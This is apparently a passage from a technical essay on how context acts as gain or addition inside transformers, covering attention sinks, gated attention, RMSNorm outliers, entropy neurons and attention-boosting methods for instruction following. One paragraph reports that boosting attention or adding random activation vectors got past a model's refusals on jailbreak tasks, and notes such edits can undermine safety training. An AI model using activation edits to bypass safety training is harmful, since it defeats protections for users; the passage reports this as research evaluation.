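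| | Normalization in visual cortex | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | Neurons | Tokens |
| Constant in the denominator | σⁿ | None |
| Sum over the pool | Rises with the drive, towards γ | Always 1 |
| Output | One response per neuron | One weighted average of value vectors |

The missing constant matters most because, without it, adding the same amount to every attention score has no effect. The addition multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. A head therefore can't reduce its output by lowering all its scores together. *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (2020) shows that the output always lies in the convex hull of the value vectors, meaning it is a weighted average of them. If all those vectors are long and point in similar directions, the head has to output a long vector in a similar direction, whether or not it is useful for the current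 token.

### The attention sink as a volume control

Trained models get around this with an attention sink, a token that receives much attention but has a short value vector. It is usually the first token of the prompt.

Suppose a head attends to two content tokens, each with a logit of 1, and a sink with a logit of 0. The content tokens contribute 2.72 each to the softmax denominator and the sink contributes 1, so the content tokens together get 5.44 / 6.44, or 0.84, of the attention. If the sink's logit rises to 3, it contributes 20.09, and the content tokens' share falls to 5.44 / 25.52, or 0.21. The two content tokens still have equal weights. If the sink's value vector is zero, the head's output keeps its direction and shrinks to about a quarter of its length.

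In general, if C is the sum of exp(sⱼ) over the content tokens and b is the sink's logit, the output is

G × (weighted average of the content tokens' values), with G = C / (C + eᵇ)

G is the sigmoid of ln C − b, so the sink works like a gate on the head. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives implicit gates of this kind. The sink takes the place of the missing σⁿ. Unlike the constant σ, b depends on the current token's query, so G is an input-dependent gain.

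This works as a pure gain only if the sink's value vector is negligible. Otherwise, the head also adds (1 − G) times that vector, which mixes gain with shift. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) interprets sinks as a null operation, with an explicit condition on the length of the value vector, and tests this by intervention. The effect also depends on which logit changes. If the first content token's logit rises from 1 to 2 while the sink stays at 0, its weight rises from 0.42 to 0.67 and the other content token's weight falls from 0.42 to 0.24. This turns the output towards the first token's value vector, which a single gain can't describe.

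Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, prove that a head with nothing to contribute may have no alternative to a sink. Suppose every content token's value vector extends at least c₁ in some common direction, and the sink's value vector has a length of at most c₀. To keep its output no longer than δ, the head has to give the sink a weight of at least

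(c₁ − δ) / (c₀ + c₁)

With c₁ = 1, c₀ = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the sink needs 86% of the attention. If we add 1 to the softmax denominator, the head no longer needs a real token as the sink. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) traces this proposal to Miller (2023). The added 1 acts as a sink with a logit of 0 and no value vector, and it shrinks all the real tokens' weights by the same factor.

### Context enters by addition

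So far the gain applies to what a head gathers from other tokens. The attention block then adds the result to the current token's activation h:

h′ = h + attention output

Only attention moves information between tokens, so earlier tokens can affect the current one only through this sum. At the first layer, h is the token's embedding, which is the same in every context, so context only adds a vector there. A division sets the weights used to compute that vector, but it does not rescale h.

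However, the added vector depends on the query, so the same context adds different vectors to different tokens. If only the share of a head's attention that goes to the sink varies, the vectors it adds all lie along one line and their size depends on the input, which was the second hypothesis in the first section's table. If the balance of attention between content tokens also varies, the direction changes.

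Context does scale one copy of the current token's signal, because the token attends to itself and its value vector is part of the average. With no earlier tokens, that vector has a weight of 1. If the context contributes three times as much to the softmax denominator as the token itself, the weight falls to 0.25. The original h still passes through the residual stream unscaled.

From the second layer on, the queries, keys and values also depend on what earlier layers have added. An addition in one layer can therefore produce a mixture of gain and shift in later layers, as in the gated MLP example.

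The same arithmetic applies to steering vectors. Suppose an experimenter adds a vector r to every token's activation. If we ignore normalization and hold the attention weights fixed, every value vector changes by W_V r, where W_V is the matrix that produces the values. Because the attention weights sum to one, the head's output also changes by W_V r, however the head distributes its attention. If the experimenter adds r only at some tokens, the output changes by W_V r times the total attention weight on those tokens, which depends on context.

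*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) finds that refusal steering in three models acts mainly through the attention values and the MLP blocks, and hardly at all through queries or keys. However, *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports that steering can shift attention weight away from tokens that a task depends on, more often at higher strengths, and that this lowers task performance. A change to the query shifts attention only if it changes some tokens' scores more than others'.

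### Gated attention

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave attention heads an explicit gain. They multiplied each head's output Y by a gate that depends on the current token's normalized activation X:

Y′ = Y ⊙ sigmoid(XW)

W is a learned matrix. The sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, so the gate can only scale the output down. The table shows results for models with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better.

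| Change to each head's output | Perplexity | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| Sigmoid gate for each dimension | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| One sigmoid gate per head | 5.792 | 7.3% |
| Learned gate that ignores the input | 5.917 | 36.4% |

Adding a gate that responds to the input almost eliminates the sink, while a learned gate that is the same for every input removes much less of it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a separate set of models. On its measure of how common sinks are, models with an input-dependent gate on each head scored 6.4% and those with a fixed gate scored 41.3%, at the same perplexity. This is good evidence that one function of a sink is to provide input-dependent gain.

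Qiu and colleagues also tried adding the gate's output to Y instead of multiplying. This gave a perplexity of 5.821, and they concluded that multiplying is better. However, the additive version also replaced the sigmoid with SiLU, and multiplying with SiLU gave almost the same perplexity, 5.822. The multiplicative version did better on three of the four benchmarks they reported, but the improvement in perplexity seems to come from the sigmoid rather than from multiplication.

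A gate and a sink can have exactly the same effect. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes a released model with one gate per head, shows this with a line of algebra. If Z is the softmax denominator and g is the number that goes into the sigmoid, then

sigmoid(g) × output = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) vⱼ / (Z + e⁻ᵍ Z)

The gate is equivalent to a sink that contributes e⁻ᵍ Z to the denominator and has no value vector. In the earlier example, a gate with g = −1.31 would have the same effect as the sink with a logit of 3.

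*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) explains that a gate on a head's output can suppress the same earlier token by different amounts for different queries, while a gate on the value vector changes that token's contribution before any query attends to it. Both gates scale only what the head adds to the residual stream. In the first layer, X contains only the current token, so context can influence a gate only after an earlier layer has added information about the context. A gate also scales any steering effect that passes through its head, so the size of a fixed steering vector's effect may depend on context.

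### Multiplying attention to an instruction

Several groups have used this gain as an intervention by multiplying the attention a model gives to an instruction and measuring whether the model complies more often.

The first widely used method was PASTA, which Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, tested on LLaMA-7B and GPT-J. In selected heads, it multiplies the weights of all tokens outside a highlighted span by 0.01 and rescales the weights to sum to one again, which is equivalent to boosting the span a hundredfold. To select the heads, they steered each one separately on up to 1,000 examples from each of four tasks and kept those that helped across tasks. LLaMA-7B's average score rose from 67.3 to 95.5, or to 85.9 when they left the tested task out of the selection. On a task that required answers in JSON, a data format, LLaMA-7B did worse with every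 head steered than with no steering. On the same task, PASTA raised GPT-J's share of valid JSON from 28.8% to 91.5% but lowered its share of correct answers from 25.1% to 18.6%.

Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, dropped the selection of heads. Their method, InstABoost, adds a constant B to the logit of every instruction token in every head and layer. This multiplies the numerators of those tokens' weights by eᴮ before the division, which is where attention acts in Reynolds and Heeger's model. The resulting change in the weights depends on where they started. With eᴮ = 10:

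| Instruction's share before | Share after | Factor for instruction tokens | Factor for all other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9.2 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 53% | 5.3 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 91% | 1.8 | 0.18 |

So the same constant produces different gains in different heads and contexts. Where the instruction already receives a large share of the attention, the boost mainly reduces attention to everything else, including the question the model should answer.

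Guardieiro and colleagues compared InstABoost with prompting, steering vectors and other attention methods on 15 tasks with Llama 3 8B Instruct. They chose the multiplier, between 1 and 20, using separate examples. Compared with the instruction alone, boosting raised success from 69% to 88% on tasks that asked for an emotion and from 86% to 93% on questions about an AI persona. Success stayed at 62.5% on general questions and fell slightly on toxicity, from 64% to 62%.

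On jailbreaking tasks, the rate of getting past the model's refusals rose from 0% to 59%. But adding a random vector to the activations succeeded 83% of the time, so these refusals were easy to disrupt, and the 59% is weak evidence for anything specific to attention. The result also means that someone who can edit a model's attention can use the same method against its safety training.

Strong steering vectors made the text repetitive or incoherent, while too much attention to the instruction made answers irrelevant. SpotLight, a method by Venkateswaran and Contractor, raises the instruction's share of attention whenever it falls below a target. With a target of 40% and an instruction to sound sad, the model only expressed sadness when asked to define art.

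Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, measured this side effect in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on maths problems that required a particular answer format.

| Method | Correct format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| PASTA, standard setting | 99.2% | 48.1% |
| SpotLight, standard setting | 98.8% | 38.0% |
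| SpotLight, milder setting | 95.4% | 78.7% |
| Kang and Kim's method | 99.1% | 86.9% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 98.9% | 87.1% |

The paper's own method, DIRECTER, adjusts the steering strength at every token. It multiplies the instruction's keys by 100 and accepts the resulting token only if the unsteered model gave it at least half the probability of the most likely token. If not, it halves the number of steered layers and tries again. This avoided the loss of accuracy, but a few worked examples in the prompt worked equally well on this task. On IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, examples barely helped, while DIRECTER raised the average score from 77.5% to 81.8%.

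Multiplying a key also differs from adding a constant to its logit, because it multiplies the logit itself. A positive logit rises, but a negative one falls, and the token then receives less attention. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, amplify only part of the key:

k′ = k + gPk

P is a projection onto directions that they associate with relevance, and g is the gain along those directions. They tested the method, SEKA, on prompts that give an old fact and a new one, and counted how often the model preferred the new one. SEKA raised this rate from 39% to 99% for Qwen3-8B, while PASTA raised it to 93%. On Gemma 3 12B, PASTA reached only 68%, and on a pronoun-replacement task it lowered the score from 94 to 68. The choice of heads mattered here too. Without steering, Qwen3-4B scored 91 on the stricter pronoun measure. With random directions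 in place of the learned ones, it scored 89 when they steered only selected heads and 37 when they steered all of them.

Editing the value vectors avoids the competition between tokens. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) multiplied the values of a system instruction by 3.5 and those of a conflicting user instruction by 0.25, in heads that favoured the user's instruction. At the edited layer, this scales each token's contribution without changing the others, so it is closer to a pure gain than reweighting attention is. In tests where the two instructions conflicted, for example over whether to answer in English or French, compliance with the system instruction rose from below 18% to between 70% and 92%. Compliance was 58% to 79% with reweighted attention, and at most 32% with a sentence stressing the instruction.

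The method also had side effects. Steering all heads instead of the selected ones raised the rate of degenerate, repetitive output fourteenfold, though only to 0.29%. When Zeng and colleagues scaled the whole system and user messages instead of just the conflicting phrases, Llama 3.1 8B's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 66.1 to 57.6. They also applied the method where the system and user instructions agreed, and where it should therefore have changed nothing. Most scores moved by about three points or less, but the two safety scores fell by 8.6 and 7.5 points. Anyone planning to use such a method as a safeguard should test it on inputs without a conflict. *The Safety Operator* (2026) similarly criticizes PASTA, SEKA and InstABoost for amplifying the instruction on every input, even when the request is harmless.

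### Whether attention weights measure influence

An old objection to interpreting attention weights comes from Jain and Wallace (2019). In *Attention is not Explanation*, they found that learned weights often did not correlate with other measures of an input's importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. They also found such alternative weights, but these did poorly on a simple diagnostic test. Both papers' experiments used recurrent networks, so neither result carries over directly to large transformers.

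The sink supports part of the objection. In Qiu and colleagues' ungated model, the first token received nearly half the attention, although a sink contributes little content. Treating the weights as influence would make it the most important token in the prompt. A better measure multiplies the weight by the value vector. Zeng and colleagues also project this product onto the direction that raises the logit of the predicted token, which gives each token's direct contribution to that logit through each head. Their calculation ignores normalization and whatever later layers do with the contribution.

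The objection applies less to the boosting experiments because they change the attention weights and observe what the model does. They show that a larger gain on an instruction is often enough to produce compliance, but not that ordinary prompts produce compliance this way, for which there is less evidence. *HIPO* (2026) reports that a model trained to obey its system prompt also came to attend to it more, but this is a correlation. When Zeng and colleagues added their sentence stressing the system instruction, the pattern of heads that favoured the user's instruction hardly changed.

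Li and colleagues compared the keys for the same words in prompts with a relevant question and with an irrelevant one, using 26 passages from 10 pairs of prompts. In some heads of a small Qwen3 model, relevance moved the keys in a consistent direction. If such a shift adds Δ to a key, it adds q · Δ / √d to the token's logit and multiplies the numerator of its attention weight by exp(q · Δ / √d). In those heads, context would then produce a gain by adding to the keys.

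## Normalization layers and gated units as gain

RMSNorm divides a token's whole activation by a single number before each block receives it, so an addition in one dimension changes the block's input in all the others. For example, the four-dimensional activation (3, 4, 0, 0) has a root-mean-square size of √((9 + 16) / 4), or 2.5. If every learned scale is 1, RMSNorm turns it into (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). If context then adds 12 in the third dimension, the size rises to 6.5 and the output becomes (0.46, 0.62, 1.85, 0). The first two outputs shrink to 0.38 times their earlier values, even though context added nothing to those dimensions.

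For a push p at right angles to the existing activation h, the factor is

|h| / √(|h|² + |p|²)

where the bars stand for length. Here that is 5/13. If the activation had been ten times as long, (30, 40, 0, 0), the same push would have given a factor of 0.97. A steering vector with a fixed coefficient therefore weakens the other signals most where the activation is short. A push can also strengthen them. Subtracting 4 from the second dimension leaves (3, 0, 0, 0), and the first output rises from 1.2 to 2.

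Normalization leaves the 3 and the 4 in the residual stream unchanged, because each block reads a normalized copy. The final RMSNorm has no such bypass, because the model computes the logits from its output.

### How RMSNorm differs from the brain's normalization

If we leave out the learned scales and square RMSNorm's output, we get the normalization equation from visual cortex:

(outputᵢ)² = d xᵢ² / (dε + Σₖ xₖ²)

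Here xᵢ is the activation in dimension i, d is the number of dimensions, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The exponent n is 2, γ is d, and σ² is dε.

The constant ε in RMSNorm is far smaller than σ, its counterpart in the brain. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) gives ε as 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵, which matters only for activations much shorter than √(εd). With d = 2,880 dimensions and the larger ε, √(εd) is 0.17. In the V1 example, σ was 0.2, well within the range of contrasts, so the neuron's response varied with the strength of the stimulus. RMSNorm gives almost the same output when the whole activation doubles, because it keeps the relative sizes of the components but discards the overall length.

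The normalization pools also differ. In visual cortex, a second stimulus can enter the pool directly. RMSNorm pools only the dimensions of one token, weighted equally, so other tokens affect the sum only through attention.

Firing rates also can't be negative, so more drive to the pool always means more suppression. Activations can be negative, so an addition can cancel part of the existing activation. When it does, the activation gets shorter and the gain on everything else rises, as in the subtraction above.

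### Large activations that rescale the rest

Trained models contain dimensions that behave much like the 12 in the example. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that two dimensions of the first token exceed 1,000 in Qwen3-235B-A22B. Researchers call such extreme values on particular tokens massive activations. One of these dimensions is also unusually large for most other tokens, whatever the text. Qiu and colleagues call a dimension like this a residual sink, by analogy with the attention sink, and found at least one in every model they examined. gpt-oss has a learned substitute for the attention sink and no massive activations, but it still has residual sinks.

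Their hypothesis, outlier-driven rescaling, is that these large values serve mainly to enlarge a denominator. Attention sinks enlarge the denominator in the softmax, and residual sinks enlarge the one in RMSNorm. If the outlier's magnitude is r times the activation's length, and its learned scale is close to zero, the size of RMSNorm's output is at most √(1 − r²) times the largest learned scale. In the example, r is 12/13, so this factor is again 0.38.

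The learned scales fit this account. In one model, most were near 1, but the scale on dimension 304, the residual sink, was as low as 0.004. That scale would reduce the 1.85 in the example to 0.007. The outlier would weaken the other dimensions and then almost disappear, leaving something close to a pure gain.

Qiu and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens, changing one or more components at a time. The table shows each model's largest activation and final loss, where a lower loss is better.

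| Change to the model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Clip activations at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Clip activations at 100 or 10 | – | Training diverged |
| Replace RMSNorm with a tanh curve | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clip at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention, tanh curve | 32 | 2.041 |
| Gated attention, tanh curve followed by a gate | 53 | 1.969 |
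| Gated attention, PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention, GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

The tanh curve acts on each dimension separately, so a large value in one dimension can't affect the others. Without normalization the outliers almost vanished, as the hypothesis predicts, but the loss rose by 0.252. That increase probably overstates the importance of rescaling, because the tanh model could train only at a learning rate about nine times lower. With gated attention it could train at a higher rate, and the increase shrank to 0.084. Adding a gate after the tanh curve brought the loss to within 0.018 of the GatedNorm model's. Explicit gates therefore recovered most of the performance lost by removing normalization.

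Clipping limited the outliers but kept the normalization. In the ordinary model, a limit of 100 made training fail, but with gated attention, even a limit of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. Most of the dependence on very large activations therefore seems to come from attention. Residual sinks matter much less to the loss, and differences of a few thousandths may be partly due to chance variation between training runs.

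PreAffine multiplies each dimension by a learned number before RMSNorm. The model can then produce the large value inside the normalization step instead of carrying it in the residual stream. One of these multipliers reached 7.19, while the ordinary learned scale on the same dimension was 0.06.

GatedNorm puts an input-dependent gain after the division. If y is the output of RMSNorm, the block receives

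y′ = y ⊙ sigmoid(W₂ swish(W₁ y))

W₁ reduces y to a few numbers, 16 for example, and W₂ expands them, so the gate adds little overhead. With this gate, the learned scale furthest from 1 was 0.73, so the model no longer suppressed any dimension strongly. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, GatedNorm raised the average score on eleven benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8, though more than a third of that increase came from one mathematics test.

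A variant with one gate for the whole activation reduced the residual sinks about as much as GatedNorm did but hardly improved performance. This supports the idea that the sinks provide a single common gain. It also means that GatedNorm's better results come from scaling each dimension separately, which a common divisor can't do.

Large activations may have another function, reducing gradients during training. The backward pass, which computes how to change the weights, also divides by the activation's size, so a larger activation receives smaller gradients. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, removed large channels one at a time at the token that served as the attention sink. The gradient rose as the activation's root-mean-square size fell, and the product of the two stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. On this account, the large values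 mainly reduce the gradients that reach the sink token from all later tokens. Qiu and colleagues made their changes before training, so we can't use their losses to separate this effect from rescaling in the forward pass. Their results leave open why training needs rescaling at all.

### A gain that is the same for every input

A residual sink that is large in every context isn't yet an example of context acting as gain. Call its value K and the length of the rest of the activation r. RMSNorm multiplies the rest by

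√d / √(K² + r²)

If K is much larger than r, this is close to √d / K for every input. One could then replace the division with a fixed number and build that number into the neighbouring weights.

A constant K changes how the rest of the activation behaves, because K² takes the place of the missing σ². In the example, doubling the first two dimensions from (3, 4) to (6, 8) while the third stays at 12 raises their normalized values by 66%. Without the 12, doubling them would leave their normalized values unchanged. So a residual sink can make RMSNorm preserve information about signal strength that it would otherwise discard. But this effect is a fixed property of the model, and context affects the gain only by changing r or K.

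K appears to change little. Residual sinks stay in the same dimensions across inputs, and PreAffine could replace much of their size with fixed parameters. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* similarly describes massive activations as implicit parameters. McClendon and colleagues found that the same three channels were largest at the sink token across ten unrelated passages.

In *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of treating such a term as constant. They studied hybrid models, in which recurrent layers replace most attention layers and store earlier tokens in a matrix of fixed size. Between 69% and 99.7% of the squared size of these matrices lay along one fixed direction per head. After the head's normalization, this component acts as a bias and as a gain on the remaining content. Replacing it with its average over other prompts raised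 the loss by only 0.002 nats per token, so the gain is almost the same for every prompt.

### Entropy neurons

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a mechanism in GPT-2 and several other models in which context does set the gain. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which predates RMSNorm and also subtracts the activation's mean and adds a learned bias. Earlier researchers had noticed a few neurons in the last MLP block with large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. These neurons are called entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens.

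The final linear map, or unembedding, turns the residual stream into logits, but some directions of the residual stream have almost no effect on the result. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 residual stream dimensions and 50,257 logits, there are about a dozen such directions. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to these directions. Their output makes the activation longer, so LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the logits move closer together.

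Suppose one token leads another by 2 nats, so it is 7.4 times as likely. If an entropy neuron doubles the length of the final activation, the lead falls to 1 nat and the ratio to 2.7. The model is less confident, but the same token still ranks first.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism by replacing a neuron's activity with its average and measuring the change in loss, first normally and then with LayerNorm's divisor held at its original value. The two results were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed substantially for six entropy neurons. For some of those six, most of the effect disappeared when the divisor couldn't change.

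Repeated text in the context activates these neurons. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sequences of 100 tokens, each repeated once. During the repetition, the model predicts the next token with high confidence, and one entropy neuron becomes much more active. Limiting that neuron to its average activity from the first pass reduced the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been restraining the model's confidence. Disabling three attention heads that detect repetition brought the neuron's activity close to its level on the first pass. Repetition in the context therefore changes the gain on the output by acting through attention, then this neuron, and then the final division.

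Such a gain also scales a steering vector's contribution to the logits, so context can weaken the vector's effect even if the model's preferred answer stays the same.

Entropy neurons aren't perfect gain controls. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, gave models false statements such as "Paris is the capital of Italy" and asked for the fact again. They then replaced the entropy neurons' activity with its average. Phi-1.5 switched to the false answer on 2.5% of the prompts where it had given neither the true answer nor the false one, compared with 0.3% when they did the same to random neurons. It switched on only 0.4% of the prompts where it had given the true answer. The researchers always took the most likely token, and scaling every logit by the same factor can't change that token. The switches must therefore come from some other effect of these neurons,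 such as the small amount they write directly to the logits.

### Running GPT-2 without LayerNorm

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed this gain by replacing LayerNorm's divisor with a fixed average, which leaves only a linear operation. They fine-tuned the model after each replacement, with an extra loss term that encouraged activations at different positions to have the same size. The table gives the loss on held-out web text. The middle column shows a control model that received the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm.

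| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

Removing LayerNorm raised the loss by between 0.014 and 0.067, and longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap. Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm can't play a substantial role in language modelling. Their results support a narrower claim, that a GPT-2 model can learn to do without an input-dependent divisor. The original models depend on theirs, because removing every LayerNorm at once damaged them beyond repair. Fine-tuning also changed the activations to suit a fixed divisor. In GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's activation grew to about 3,600 before fine-tuning but stayed between roughly 300 and 500 afterward.

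The effect on confidence matches what Stolfo and colleagues found. Without LayerNorm, the average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. Replacing the activity of the model's three strongest entropy neurons with an average no longer changed the loss. Baroni and colleagues suspect that other causes contributed to the overconfidence because it seemed too large for these neurons alone to explain.

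Average loss also hides rare failures. On the Pile, a more varied collection of text, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, but the median rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. A very small number of sequences caused the difference. They contained tokens that were absent from the fine-tuning data, such as control characters, and the model was probably extremely overconfident on them. A fixed divisor does not limit the logits when an unfamiliar input produces a very long activation vector.

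When interpretability researchers estimate how much an attention head contributes to a logit, they usually take the shortcut of holding the final LayerNorm divisor at its recorded value. In the original GPT-2 Small, this estimate differed from the head's actual direct effect by 49% of the average effect, while in the models without LayerNorm the error was zero.

### Splitting a change in log-odds

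Measuring the divisor avoids that error. Mohammadpour and Franke measured it in 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (September 2026). The training sequences were groups of three tokens in random order. One token, the parent, was positive or negative with equal probability. The other two, its children, each matched the parent's sign with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the set of tokens.

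With p = 0.8, one positive child makes the log-odds of a positive parent ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39 nats. Two positive children double this to 2.77. But attention in these models averages the tokens rather than adding them, so the part of the activation that represents a positive sign is about the same size after two children as after one. A later part of the model has to amplify it to double the log-odds.

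The log-odds, apart from a constant that comes from LayerNorm's bias, are N/σ. N is what the model has written along the direction that separates the two possible parent tokens, and σ is the final LayerNorm's divisor. The ratio between the two cases therefore splits exactly:

(N₂/σ₂) / (N₁/σ₁) = (N₂/N₁) × (σ₁/σ₂)

The subscripts give the number of children. N₂/N₁ is the written part of the change, and σ₁/σ₂ is the normalization part. Mohammadpour and Franke found that normalization accounted for most of the increase.

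This happens because the activation becomes shorter after the second child. Each token has a component that identifies which of the three variables it stands for, and averaging two different tokens partly cancels these components. Suppose each identity component has length 1, the components point 120 degrees apart, and the sign component has length 0.3 and is at right angles to them. After one child, the activation's length is 1.04, and the sign component is 0.29 of that length. After two children, the identity part has length 0.5 and the whole activation 0.58, so the same sign component is 0.51 of the length. After normalization, the sign component is therefore 1.8 times as large as it was with one child.

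For one set of tokens in each model, training never required predicting the parent after both children. In those cases the activation shrank only 67% as much as usual, and the log-odds fell short of the correct value. The error in the model's belief therefore came largely from the wrong divisor.

Mohammadpour and Franke also pushed the activation along the sign direction by a fixed amount. The push moved the parent's log-odds about σ₁/σ₂ times as far after two children as after one, where σ is the divisor. The same push thus had a larger effect in the context with more evidence. They caution that the results don't transfer directly to large models. The split itself needs only N and σ, which one can record in any model with a final normalization layer.

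### What a push does inside a gated MLP

The earlier expansion of a gated MLP left the curve aside. To include it, let a be the projection of one hidden unit that goes through the curve φ, and let u be the other projection, so that the unit's output is φ(a)u. A push to the activation changes a by δ and u by ε, and the output becomes

φ(a + δ)(u + ε) = φ(a)u + [φ(a + δ) − φ(a)]u + φ(a)ε + [φ(a + δ) − φ(a)]ε

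The table uses the Swish curve to show how a unit with a = 1 and u = 3 changes when a push adds δ = 1 and ε = 0.5.

| Term | Value | Role |
|---|---|---|
| φ(a)u | 2.19 | Original output |
| [φ(a + δ) − φ(a)]u | 3.09 | The push changes the gain on u |
| φ(a)ε | 0.37 | The existing gate scales what the push adds to u |
| [φ(a + δ) − φ(a)]ε | 0.52 | The push multiplies itself |

The second term multiplies the existing signal u and is the largest change here. The third grows with the existing gate but not with u. The fourth grows roughly with the square of the push. For small pushes, one can drop it and replace the bracket in the second term with φ′(a)δ, where φ′ is the slope of the curve. This gives the expansion in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which calls the two remaining changes the gated and un-gated paths. The paper uses the expansion to compare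 a push with a small change to the MLP's weights, and this comparison can also be made exact.

If a stays at 1 and only u varies, the slope-and-intercept test gives a straight line:

new output = 2.41 × (old output) + 0.88

The gain of 2.41 is φ(2)/φ(1), and the intercept is φ(2) × 0.5. But a normally varies with the input too. At a = 5, the same push gives a gain of only 1.21. At a = 0, the gate is closed and the output before the push is zero, so no finite gain describes the change. A fixed push therefore applies a gain that varies across units and inputs. The MLP's output matrix then mixes the units, so the change in the residual stream usually has a different direction for different inputs.

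RMSNorm also shrinks the existing parts of a and u when a push lengthens the activation. Where φ is nearly linear, multiplying both by 0.38 multiplies their product by 0.15.

Multiplying two projections also explains how models produce massive activations. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that when one input channel x of a gated MLP becomes very large, the output grows as x² times a fixed vector. In the second layer of LLaMA-3.2-1B, one channel was 8.8 for the first token and at most about 1 for the others, and only the first token developed massive activations. When Mao and colleagues fed this MLP random numbers, it produced massive activations if the largest number was in that channel, but not if it was in either of two other channels.

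Replacing Swish with a sigmoid limits this growth, because one of the two factors can't exceed 1. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, this reduced the largest activation from 6,000 to 1,300 and raised the loss by 0.011. Once the model had gated attention and GatedNorm, the sigmoid version's loss was 1.948, slightly below the Swish version's 1.951. Qiu and colleagues infer that much of SwiGLU's usual advantage comes from producing the large values that RMSNorm then uses to rescale everything else.

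## Rewriting a prompt as a change of weights

One can also describe a prompt's effect as a change in the weights that process the current token. Weights multiply activations, so this seems to support the gain account. In 2025 Dherin and colleagues proved that this description can be exact for one token passing through one transformer block. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the theorem to recent models.

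### The theorem for one token

Let h be the current token's activation after the attention block has added its output, when the token appears without the context. Let h_C be the same activation with the context present, and call the difference δ = h_C − h. If we leave normalization aside, an older MLP block with a bias b at the end turns h into

output = h + W₂ φ(W h) + b

where W and W₂ are the MLP's two matrices and φ is its curve. To get the output that the context would have produced while still feeding in h, we make two changes:

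W becomes W + (W δ) hᵀ / |h|²

b becomes b + δ

Here hᵀ is h written as a row, so (W δ) hᵀ is a column times a row. The product is a rank-one matrix, meaning that all its rows are multiples of hᵀ. After the first change, multiplying the new matrix by h gives W h + W δ, since hᵀh = |h|². This equals W h_C, so the curve and the second matrix receive the same inputs as they would with the context. The second change makes up for the residual stream, which still carries h instead of h_C.

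If W has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and the context moves the activation h from (1, 1) to (3, 1), then δ is (2, 0). W maps the original activation to (3, 1) and the shifted one to (5, 1). The patch, (W δ) hᵀ / |h|², has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). Adding it to W gives a matrix with rows (2, 3) and (0, 1), which maps the original activation (1, 1) to (5, 1), the same output W gives with the context.

Suppose the context adds the same (2, 0) to every token, which is the simplest additive shift. We can try the first token's patch on two others.

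| Activation without context | W's output with the context | Patched W's output without it |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (5, 1) | (5, 1) |
| (2, 2) | (8, 2) | (10, 2) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The patch is exact for the token we computed it from and wrong for the others. It adds twice the correct amount to the second token and nothing to the third, because its effect is proportional to how far an activation extends along (1, 1). If the first layer had a bias, we could have added W δ to it instead, which would have been correct for all three tokens.

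As in the first section, a single input can't separate a gain from a shift, and the theorem concerns a single input.

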